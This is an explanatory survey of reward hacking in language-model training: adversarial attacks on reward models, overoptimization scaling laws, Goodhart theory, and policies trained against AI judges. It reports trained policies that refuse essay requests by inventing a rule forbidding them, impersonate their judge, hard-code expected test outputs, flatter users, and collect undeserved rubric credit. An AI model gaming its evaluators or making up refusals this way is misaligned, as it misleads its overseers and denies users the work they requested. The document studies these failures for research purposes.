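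### Rewarding a policy for finding errors

Bukharin and colleagues ran this comparison. Their adversarial policy, like their ordinary one, started as an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and learned only from the scores of its finished answers. The main change was to the reward. Write r₁ for the score from the reward model under attack and r₂ for the score from a second reward model. Both are scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then

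reward = r₁ − λ·r₂, if r₁ > T

reward = r₁ − C, otherwise

T is the target's average score for the starting model's answers to the same prompt. C is a constant that makes any answer scoring below T worth less than any answer scoring above it. The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ, so a low score from the second model counted for far more than a high score from the target.

Suppose λ is 10 and T is 0. A good answer that both models score at 1 earns 1 − 10 = −9. A bad answer that the target scores at 0.5 and the second model at −2 earns 0.5 + 20 = 20.5. Ordinary training would favour the good answer because its target score is higher, but the adversarial reward favours the bad one by almost 30 points.

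In the synthetic setting, the target and the second model were trained on the same data in different orders, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model was the gold standard. The loose success criterion requires only that the target prefer an answer that the gold standard ranks lower. The strict criterion requires the answer to be far worse than the starting model's usual ones. With the best of four attempts per prompt, the adversarial policy met both criteria on all 128 unseen prompts, while the overtrained policy met the loose criterion on 7.6 percent and the strict one on 1.3 percent. Many of the overtrained policy's answers were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

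Even rewarding disagreement between the two reward models produced few serious exploits until the researchers tuned the reward to favour very bad answers. On the training prompts, the full method met the strict criterion 92.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.4 percent for a version that gave the two reward models equal weight and zero for a version without the threshold.

They then attacked three leading reward models, using a separately developed model as the second scorer. Four people, who did not know which method had produced which answer, judged 50 samples per method by the loose criterion:

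| Reward model under attack | Adversarial policy | Overtrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 18% |

The attacks exposed a different weakness in each model. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model did not penalize nonsense in the middle of a long text, and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model could give high scores to answers without punctuation. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly to the others, and attacks on either Nemotron model did not transfer to the other.

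AI judges mostly gave similar results for the largest model, finding exploits in 76 to 82 percent of the adversarial samples and 19 to 23 percent of the overtrained ones. They did worse on the 70-billion-parameter model, where people counted 83 percent of the attacks as successful but a 405-billion-parameter Llama judge counted only 24 percent. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial answers may fool AI judges too, in which case an experiment that uses an AI judge as its gold standard will understate exploitation.

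### What the gap measures

Extra compute doesn't explain why the directed search found so many more errors than ordinary training did. Against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, each kind of policy took about 12 hours to train on 16 A100 GPUs, or 8 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues, who measured their attacks' compute in V100 GPU-days, found that an A100 generates Go games about three times as fast as a V100. Converted roughly at that rate, the language attack used about as much compute as the pass attack and about 1 percent as much as the cyclic attack. It had a large head start, though, because it began with a trained language model instead of a random network.

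The Go results are therefore good evidence about what a deliberate search can find in a learned evaluator, but weaker evidence about ordinary training, which mostly rewards something other than finding exploits. The 100 percent figure does not predict how often a normal policy will exploit its evaluator.

The 7.6 percent figure doesn't predict that well either. By human judgment, overtraining against the three leading reward models produced exploits 18 to 24 percent of the time. These percentages have standard errors of 5 to 6 points, and the loose criterion can count small differences in quality as exploits, but the results suggest that the synthetic setting understates the problem. Its gold standard is also a reward model, so an answer that wrongly scores well on both the target and the gold standard doesn't count as an exploit.

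The objective alone doesn't explain the gap either. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) rewarded a policy only for a high score, with no second reward model, no KL penalty and no bonus for bad answers. But they set up the search so that the text reaching the reward model no longer had to be natural language. They targeted the reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. Before training, about 1 percent of the policy's outputs scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. After training, all 800 test outputs did, even though they were gibberish. Their average score was 43.8, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5.

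Random gibberish never beat GPT-5's answers in the same test, so training had to find the particular nonsense that the reward model overrates. No developer would train a chatbot this way, but the experiment shows that training for score alone can defeat a reward model completely when nothing keeps the policy near sensible text. Much of the ordinary run's safety may therefore come from where the policy starts and how far training moves it.

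Keeping a policy near sensible text helps less when the exploits look sensible too. Beigi and colleagues trained ordinary policies without a KL penalty and looked for specific faults. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, sycophancy rose from 34.1 to 67.6 percent. The share of programming answers that gamed the visible tests, for example by writing in the expected outputs, rose from 3.8 to 56.9 percent. The model also improved, becoming much more helpful and solving more held-out programming problems. An overall quality score could easily miss the faults, because answers can be better on average than the starting model's and still contain them.

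### Retraining on the exploits

Bukharin and colleagues also used their adversarial policy to improve the reward model. They paired each exploit with an ordinary answer to the same prompt, one the reward model had scored above average, and labelled the ordinary answer as better, which required no new human judgments. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and repeated the attack. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

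The retrained reward model also made ordinary training more stable. In the experiments on real preference data, policies stayed better than their starting model for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. In the synthetic setting, peak quality was only slightly higher, but quality fell much less afterwards. The full procedure took three times as much compute as conventional training, 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policies worse, perhaps because the exploits were too similar and the reward model overfit to them.

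*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit from a combination of adversarial training methods. An AI judge preferred the policies trained on the more robust reward models, and these policies had also moved less from their starting point. Stronger adversarial training was not clearly better than a medium amount.

The attack on the reward model stopped finding exploits after two rounds of retraining, while KataGo still lost most games to a new adversary after nine. But KataGo faced a harder test. The ninth Go adversary took about 1,000 GPU-days to train, while each attack on the reward model took about 8. The language attack also works only where the two reward models disagree, a limitation Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. If both models overrate the same bad answer, the adversarial reward steers the policy away from it, and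 the exploit never enters the new training data. A different or longer search might therefore still find exploits. To be useful, though, a reward model only has to stay accurate on the answers that ordinary training produces, and retraining did help with that.

How much this defence helps depends on whether the second reward model detects the error. Beigi and colleagues found that it reduced sycophancy in their 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 67.6 to 47.6 percent and test-gaming from 56.9 to 36.4 percent. Both remained well above their levels before training. They were comparing the defence with their own method, so they had less reason to tune it carefully. Their explanation for the limited improvement is still plausible: reward models trained on the same data share its biases, and a search for disagreement can't find an error that both models make.

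## How does true quality change as a policy is pushed to score higher?

When a policy trains against a fixed reward model, its true quality usually rises at first and then levels off or falls, while its score keeps going up. Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured this pattern and fitted formulas to it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

### Two fitted curves

Asking people to judge every stage of every run would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. They had it choose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these choices. Finally, they pushed a 1.2-billion-parameter policy to score well on each smaller model and checked its answers with the large one.

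They pushed the policy to score higher with reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, and with *best-of-n sampling*, which involves no training. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt, and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. This also shifts the distribution of answers, by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, measured in *nats* when the logarithm is natural. The divergence is 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 answers and 10 nats for the best of 60,000.

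Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R(d) be the average gold score, set to zero for the starting policy. The fitted curves are

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Setting each curve's slope to zero gives its peak:

- For best-of-n, a − 2bd = 0, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b).
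- For reinforcement learning, a − b·log d − b = 0, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1) and its height is b·d.

In an invented example, a is 1 and b is 0.2 for best-of-n, while a is 0.7 and b is 0.28 for reinforcement learning. The gold scores are in standard deviations:

| KL divergence (nats) | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 6.25 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.11 |
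| 10 | 1.16 | 1.19 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 1.25 (peak) |
| 100 | out of reach | 0.55 |

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning reach the same peak quality in this example, but reinforcement learning needs about three times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found the same kind of difference and concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how strongly two methods optimize. Best-of-n can't go far past its peak in practice. Reaching 20 nats would take 1.3 billion samples per prompt, and at 60,000 samples the policy in this example still has 93 percent of its peak gain. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced.

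The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000. They did not run a comparable test of the reinforcement learning formula, which probably fails when d is very small because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

In the reinforcement learning runs, *a* stayed about the same for reward models of every size, while *b* was smaller for larger ones, so true quality peaked later and higher. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Repeating the same data four times didn't help. A KL penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. Policies of two different sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

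In one of their examples, the score from the gold-standard reward model fell and then rose as a small reward model chose from more answers, which the averages don't show. The prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The small model's top choice out of 10 answers was "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the gold-standard model scored at 0.48. Its top choice out of 100 was a description of a tornado, which they scored at 0.90 and −0.34 respectively. Its top choice out of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, which the gold-standard model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. As in other synthetic experiments, the curves don't show any error that both reward models share.

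### What later experiments changed

Direct preference methods train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), uses the reward-model loss but replaces the score r(x, y) with β·log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). Training therefore raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two similar methods on summarizing Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the gold standard.

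They also found that quality rose and then fell. When the limit on KL divergence was loose, quality often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fit the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fit about as well as Gao's formula. The data therefore support a rise and fall in quality but don't determine the exact shape of the curve.

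These methods never query a frozen evaluator during training, so the decline must have another cause. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the loss depends only on the answers in the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one vote for the second over the first. A policy that gives the first and second answers half the time each minimizes the loss, but so does a policy that always gives the third, which isn't in the data. A rise and fall in quality is therefore not enough to show that a policy has searched out an evaluator's weaknesses.

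Models with 1 billion parameters also declined sooner than models with 6.9 billion. But here one network serves as both the policy and the implied reward model, so this result can't separate the effect of a stronger policy from that of a better evaluator.

More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much gain a given amount of preference data can support. In their mathematical model, every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. They prove that no policy can gain more than

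σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If K is small, the gain can grow with √K, which matches the early part of Gao's curves. Once K passes roughly log(pM), the data cannot support any further gain.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of data using a 70-billion-parameter gold standard, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, log M fit almost as well, but growth was still clearly slow. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises √(log M) by only 41 percent. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, and left policy training to future work. Their results suggest that much of what happens in best-of-n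 is ordinary selection with imperfect information.

### Noise and structured flaws

Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with score s, average true quality is then

s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the two variances are equal, answers that score 2 have an average quality of 1, and answers that score 4 have an average quality of 2. Half of the apparent gain is luck, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. Such noise makes the score too optimistic but never makes quality fall. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that something else caused the decline they saw. They mainly blame answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped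 improving answers.

A small invented example shows how such a flaw can produce a hump without any noise. A policy can give three answers. The weak one has a score and a quality of 0, and the good one has a score and a quality of 1. The exploit scores 1.5 but has a quality of 0. The policy starts out giving the weak answer about 90 percent of the time, the good one 10 percent, and the exploit 0.01 percent. The optimal policy for each strength of KL penalty follows from the formula π ∝ π₀·exp(r/β):

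| Penalty coefficient β | KL (nats) | Good answer | Exploit | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0 | 10% | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 93% | 1% | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 87% | 13% | 1.06 | 0.87 |
| 0.05 | 8.7 | 4% | 96% | 1.48 | 0.04 |

At first, most of the gain comes from replacing weak answers with good ones, which raises both score and quality. Once the weak answers are nearly gone, the score can rise only if the exploit replaces good answers. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a general, geometric version of this explanation. Training can initially improve both the stand-in reward and the true reward, but it eventually reaches a limit on what policies can do. After that, raising the stand-in reward further may require lowering the true one.

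Only structured flaws in an evaluator resemble the Go attacks. The cyclic adversary won because the same pattern of stones fooled KataGo in game after game. A policy can likewise learn that length or flattery raises its score, and use them on prompts it has never seen. Independent noise has no pattern to learn, so the answer an evaluator overrates on one prompt doesn't help predict which answer it will overrate on the next.

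### What a good evaluator can guarantee

Skalse and colleagues proved that practically every stand-in reward is hackable if all policies are possible. In their example, a robot earns one point of true reward for each of three rooms it cleans, but the stand-in reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot is limited to policies that always make the same choices, a higher stand-in reward never means fewer clean rooms.

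That changes once the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, and only 60 percent of the time. It averages 0.6 on both the stand-in reward and the true one. Another cleans the attic half the time and the kitchen every time, so it averages 0.5 on the stand-in reward but 1.5 on the true one. The worse robot now scores higher on the stand-in reward. Language models also choose at random, so the theorem is relevant to them. The problem remains even among policies that score close to the maximum on the stand-in reward.

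Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, because it ignores how likely training is to reach such policies.

Developers can instead check that a reward model is accurate on typical answers. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a low enough average error guarantees the trained policy low *regret*, meaning it loses little true reward compared with the best possible policy. But for any fixed level of error, some data distributions allow a reward model to meet that level and still produce a policy with high regret. Penalties for moving away from the starting policy don't remove the problem.

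Suppose a reward model is perfect except for one answer, which it overrates by 10 points. The starting policy gives that answer once in a billion times, so the reward model's root-mean-square error on the starting policy's answers is 0.0003 points. If training makes the policy give that answer half the time, the average error becomes 5 points.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) derives a bound on regret that includes this effect. One term multiplies the original error by √(1 + χ²), where χ² is another measure of how far the policy has moved. When a rare answer becomes common, χ² grows much faster than KL divergence. Here the multiplier is about 15,800, which turns an error of 0.0003 into about 5.

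Small errors can also matter when two answers have nearly equal scores. Suppose a policy starts out giving two answers equally often, and they score 0.80 and 0.81. With no penalty, the optimal policy always gives the second, but a tiny error that reversed the order would make it always give the first. Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that such jumps can happen and that *entropy regularization*, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied, makes the change gradual. A strong enough KL penalty has the same effect in this example.

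### When a small KL divergence gives no protection

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward model's score as true quality plus an error. They conclude that whether limiting KL divergence can make up for these errors depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution.

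Their proof uses a simple recipe for raising the average score. Choose a high threshold t, and make the policy score above t with probability 10/t. This adds about 10 points or more to the average, whatever the threshold. The cost in KL divergence depends on how often the starting policy already scores above t:

| Threshold t | New chance of scoring above t | KL, heavy tail (starting chance 1/t³) | KL, light tail (starting chance e^(−t)) |
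|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When the reward's error is heavy-tailed, a policy can keep a much higher score even as its KL divergence from the starting policy falls toward zero. If true quality is light-tailed, a policy that close to the starting policy must have almost the same average quality. Some policies can therefore earn an enormous score with hardly any real improvement, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist, but think training would more likely find other ones.

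They also prove that the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and that quality has no upper limit.

To find out which case applies, the researchers tested two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama model looked roughly normally distributed, which implies light tails. Random strings of tokens gave a similar result for the smaller model and an ambiguous one for the larger. These tests examined the scores rather than their errors, but heavy-tailed errors would usually show up in the scores. Sampling could also have missed extreme scores. Rubric scores between 0 and 1 can't have heavy tails, so a judge that uses them can't be affected by this form of catastrophic Goodhart.

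The assumption that a reward model's errors are independent of true quality is less realistic than the assumption that they are light-tailed. In Gao's experiments, true quality fell when policies were pushed hard to score higher, which should not happen if the errors are both light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depended on quality, because whatever earns an undeserved score also tends to make an answer worse.

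Even errors that average zero at every level of quality can be harmful. In one example, the reward model judges very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre answers that the model happened to overrate, so pushing the score higher doesn't keep improving the answers.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing KL divergence with *Rényi divergence*, which penalizes a policy more heavily for making rare answers common. Its order-2 version is the logarithm of the average of (π/π₀)² over the starting policy's answers. For the middle row of the table, it rises to 11.5 in the heavy-tailed case, where KL divergence is only 0.15. In the paper's experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties controlled extreme scores better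 than KL penalties did, and the scores tracked the gold standard more closely. But any such penalty also discourages the policy from adopting a rare answer that is excellent, which Hsu and colleagues describe as the general weakness of cautious methods.

### The price of a rare exploit

A rare exploit can be cheap to adopt even without heavy tails. Suppose a policy moves a share s of its outputs onto one answer, which the starting policy gives with a very small probability q, and otherwise behaves as before. The KL divergence is approximately

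s·log(s/q) + (1 − s)·log(1 − s)

If half of all outputs move onto an answer that the starting policy gives once in a billion times, this is

0.5·log(500,000,000) + 0.5·log(0.5) ≈ 10.0 − 0.3 = 9.7 nats

The answer has become 500 million times more common, but KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of that increase. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the penalty for this change is 0.97 points of reward, so net reward rises if the exploit scores at least 1.9 points above the policy's usual answers. With a coefficient of 0.001, which StepFun reported using, an advantage of 0.02 points is enough.

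Limiting KL divergence protects much better against gibberish. Kwa and colleagues used an automated search to find a string of tokens that the 7-billion-parameter reward model scored highly. The Llama model would write that string with a probability of about e^(−1340). Using it for 1 percent of outputs would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only 0.026. An exploit made of ordinary sentences can be far more probable than this string and still be very rare.

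The distance a policy must move to adopt an exploit doesn't measure how hard the exploit is to find. Choosing the best of about 43,000 answers also moves the policy 9.7 nats from its starting point, but those answers would include the one-in-a-billion exploit for only about one prompt in 23,000. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty finding the exploit at the start.

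## What do policies trained against AI judges learn to do?

A falling quality curve shows that training has gone wrong, but not what the policy has learned to write. To find out what it has learned, researchers have to read the answers or check them against something the policy never trained on. In some experiments, the policy used one trick on every prompt. In others, it gained many small amounts of undeserved credit or became better at making wrong answers look right.

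### A refusal that earns top marks

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* compares two kinds of AI judge. A *reasoning judge* writes out its thinking before it gives a score, while a non-reasoning judge gives the score immediately. The gold standard was GPT-OSS-120B, a large reasoning model with downloadable weights. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores. The non-reasoning judges learned only the scores, while the reasoning judges also learned to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning.

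The researchers used these judges to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. Almost all the policies ended up with nearly the top score from their own judge. Those trained against non-reasoning judges eventually scored poorly by the gold standard, and using a larger judge only delayed the decline. But policies trained against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters kept improving by the gold standard too.

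Gold-standard scores rose slowly until somewhere between step 700 and step 1,000, then jumped. By step 1,100, an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge had a fixed routine. Asked for a 350-word essay on the habits of successful people, it refused, claiming that the platform's rules forbid writing text. It then wrote a line marking the end of its response, added a note praising the refusal, and made up a rule that banned exactly what the user had requested. The researchers inspected over 100 outputs and found the same strategy throughout.

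GPT-OSS-120B mistook the invented rule for a real one. It reasoned that the rules disallowed 350-word essays, found nothing adversarial and settled on a score of 9. Its instructions already marked where the answer began and ended, and required it to treat answers written to game the score as very poor. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this pattern, but this did not work.

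The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with a baseline model's. The Llama policy scored 89.6 percent on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2, but only 39.1 percent on the benchmark's harder prompts, which include programming and mathematics. A second Llama policy, trained against a judge that compares two answers, scored 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on the harder prompts. It added requirements that its own answer already met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as part of the user's request.

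Tests of the judges before training had given no warning of any of this. The researchers measured how well each judge agreed with the gold standard on a fixed set of answers, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance:

| Judge | Agreement with gold standard | Gold-standard scores of policies trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, 4 billion, imitated the gold standard's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
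| Reasoning, 8 billion, imitated the gold standard's reasoning | 89.3 | High |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
| Non-reasoning, 14 billion | 87.8 | Low |
| Non-reasoning, 14 billion, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |

The policies trained against the judge with the highest agreement failed. The test answers came from the same collection as the judges' training data, and other models had written them before these policies existed. Agreement on those answers was a poor guide to how a judge would evaluate the unusual answers a policy later learned to write.

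The rows differ by whether the judge had imitated the gold standard's reasoning. A likely explanation is that the imitators also copied its weaknesses, so a trick that fooled the small judge also fooled the larger gold standard. The experiment doesn't test this directly, and GPT-4.1 shared at least part of the weakness even though it supplied none of the reasoning the judges imitated.

This exploit resembles the cyclic attack on KataGo more than any other in this section does. A single procedure works on almost any prompt, and a person would see at once that the essay is missing. The exploit transferred better than the cyclic attack, which won few games against other Go programs. The amount of search was similar. At 1,024 or more answers per step, the policy had produced at least 700,000 scored answers before the jump, compared with about 1 million games for the cyclic adversary. But this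 policy was rewarded only for scoring well, not for fooling its judge. Policies that started from two Qwen models did less well on the benchmark, so the result depends on the starting model.

### Why one trick can spread to every prompt

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar pattern in a larger model in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A frozen, weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions without seeing the reference answers. In the baseline runs, without debate to help the judge, reward kept rising while accuracy rose and then fell.

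The policy had learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge. This commentary appeared in about 90 percent of its outputs by the time training was 30 percent complete, and in almost all of them by 60 percent. The judge's own written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight of the judge's verdicts on each solution, but averaging doesn't help when the same text misleads the judge every time.

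Policies can't turn every judging error into a habit like this. In Yue and Vance (2026), *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, models of 7 and 8 billion parameters learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. One grader used an arbitrary calculation on the text to choose which 35 percent of wrong answers to accept, so its errors had no pattern. After training, this grader accepted 83 to 85 percent of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35 to 36 percent on new questions, the rate expected by chance. The policy had memorized which wrong answers the grader accepted for each training question.

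Errors with a recognizable pattern did carry over beyond the training questions. When a grader rewarded long answers, policies wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A Llama model correctly answered only twelve training questions about capitals of former states, and a strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. The model then said "I don't know" for 98 percent of the other former-state capitals it had known, including the capital of the Roman Empire. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right answer for 94 percent of the capitals it had been refusing, so it had not forgotten most of them.

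So a few errors by the judge are enough to teach the policy a general rule, if the policy can tell from the prompt or the form of its own answer when the rule applies. Impersonating the judge and inventing a rule that forbids the request hardly depend on the prompt, which may be why both spread to nearly every output.

### Small credits that add up

Rubrics break a judgment into many small decisions, and Mahmoud and colleagues found correspondingly small exploits. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on medical and science questions against either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, their panel of three frontier models used the same rubrics to grade the policy's answers to 300 test prompts.

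Their *exploitation rate* measures how much of what the policy has just learned to get credit for is undeserved. A criterion is newly credited if the judge accepts it now but rejected it 25 steps earlier. Then

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 50, and the panel unanimously rejects criteria worth 20, the rate is 40 percent.

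With the weak judge, the rate climbed from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. These figures are conservative in one respect, because a credit counts as undeserved only if the whole panel agrees that it is. But the rate can also rise when the policy runs out of real improvements, because undeserved credits then make up a larger share of the new ones. This probably contributed here, since the panel's scores levelled off while the weak judge's kept rising.

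The drop in quality also showed up on HealthBench, an outside benchmark that grades medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained against the weak judge reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained against the strong judge kept nearly all of its improvement.

Mahmoud and colleagues then used language models to sort 53,447 undeserved credits by the judge's mistake:

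- In 36.0 percent, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them, like an answer that gives a drug's dose but not how often to take it.
- In 34.6 percent, the judge credited something that the answer implied but never stated.
- In 29.4 percent, the judge accepted a related idea, or merely the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

The weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but the mix of types was almost the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy kept earning the kinds of undeserved credit that the judge had given from the start, whereas the cyclic adversary converged on one weakness. A reader would notice these undeserved credits only by checking an answer against its rubric line by line. The exploits also transferred poorly to strong judges, though a credit counted as an exploit only if three frontier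 models rejected it.

More capable policies exploited the weak judge at about the same rate. When the researchers repeated the medical experiment with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again began near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points. The larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, so they improved more in real terms, but a similar share of their new credits was undeserved. Each configuration was trained only once, so it is unclear how much the rates vary by chance.

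The weak judge's score couldn't show when to stop training, because it was still at or near its highest point when training ended. Mahmoud and colleagues found a better signal in the policy itself, which required no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the policy without it. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

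### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

Even an accurate judge can reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. After the strong-judge medical run, the panel of three models compared the trained policy's answers with those of the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when it didn't.

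On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. They grew longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined gave 90.2 percent of their weight to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6 percent to checking that claims were true or that something was absent. Rubric writers can list what belongs in a good answer much more easily than all the ways an answer could go wrong.

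This evidence is correlational, and the comparison without rubrics had its own bias. Its judges were instructed to score conciseness separately and to mark down long lists that contained errors, so the two evaluations disagree partly because they used different criteria. The dispute over KataGo's pass attack was likewise about which scoring rules to apply.

### More convincing but not more correct

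Some policies' wrong answers come to look more like right ones, even though the policies haven't learned a trick or a way around the rubric. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer grade-school math problems and judge its own answers without a reference solution. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by requiring a format that left little room for working out the answer.

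After training, the judge accepted 94 percent of answers, up from 72 percent, but accuracy stayed at about 20 percent. A more lenient judge can't fully explain the rise, because a frozen copy of the original model also accepted more of the policy's wrong answers, going from 65 percent before training to 89 percent after. The later wrong answers were shorter and neatly laid out, but contained faulty arithmetic. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed.

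Separate judges fail in the same way. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) describes a 0.5-billion-parameter policy trained against a frozen 3-billion-parameter judge. On held-out problems, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 57 to 91 percent while the policy's accuracy fell from 33 to 25 percent. On one problem, a larger policy correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer. Anyone who redoes the addition will find the mistake, but nothing else about the answer looks suspicious.

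Zhou also showed the first policy's wrong answers to judges it had not trained against. The last row counts an answer as accepted only if the Qwen3 4-billion, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted it:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 48% | 57% |
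| All three families together | 44% | 55% |

These judges were poor to begin with, so the last column overstates what training achieved. Training added 20 points for the larger Qwen judge but only 9 for Llama. Wang found weaker transfer. Wrong answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly worked on a Llama judge, and those that had fooled larger Qwen judges worked only partly. Other systems share the weakness to very different degrees, as with the cyclic attack.

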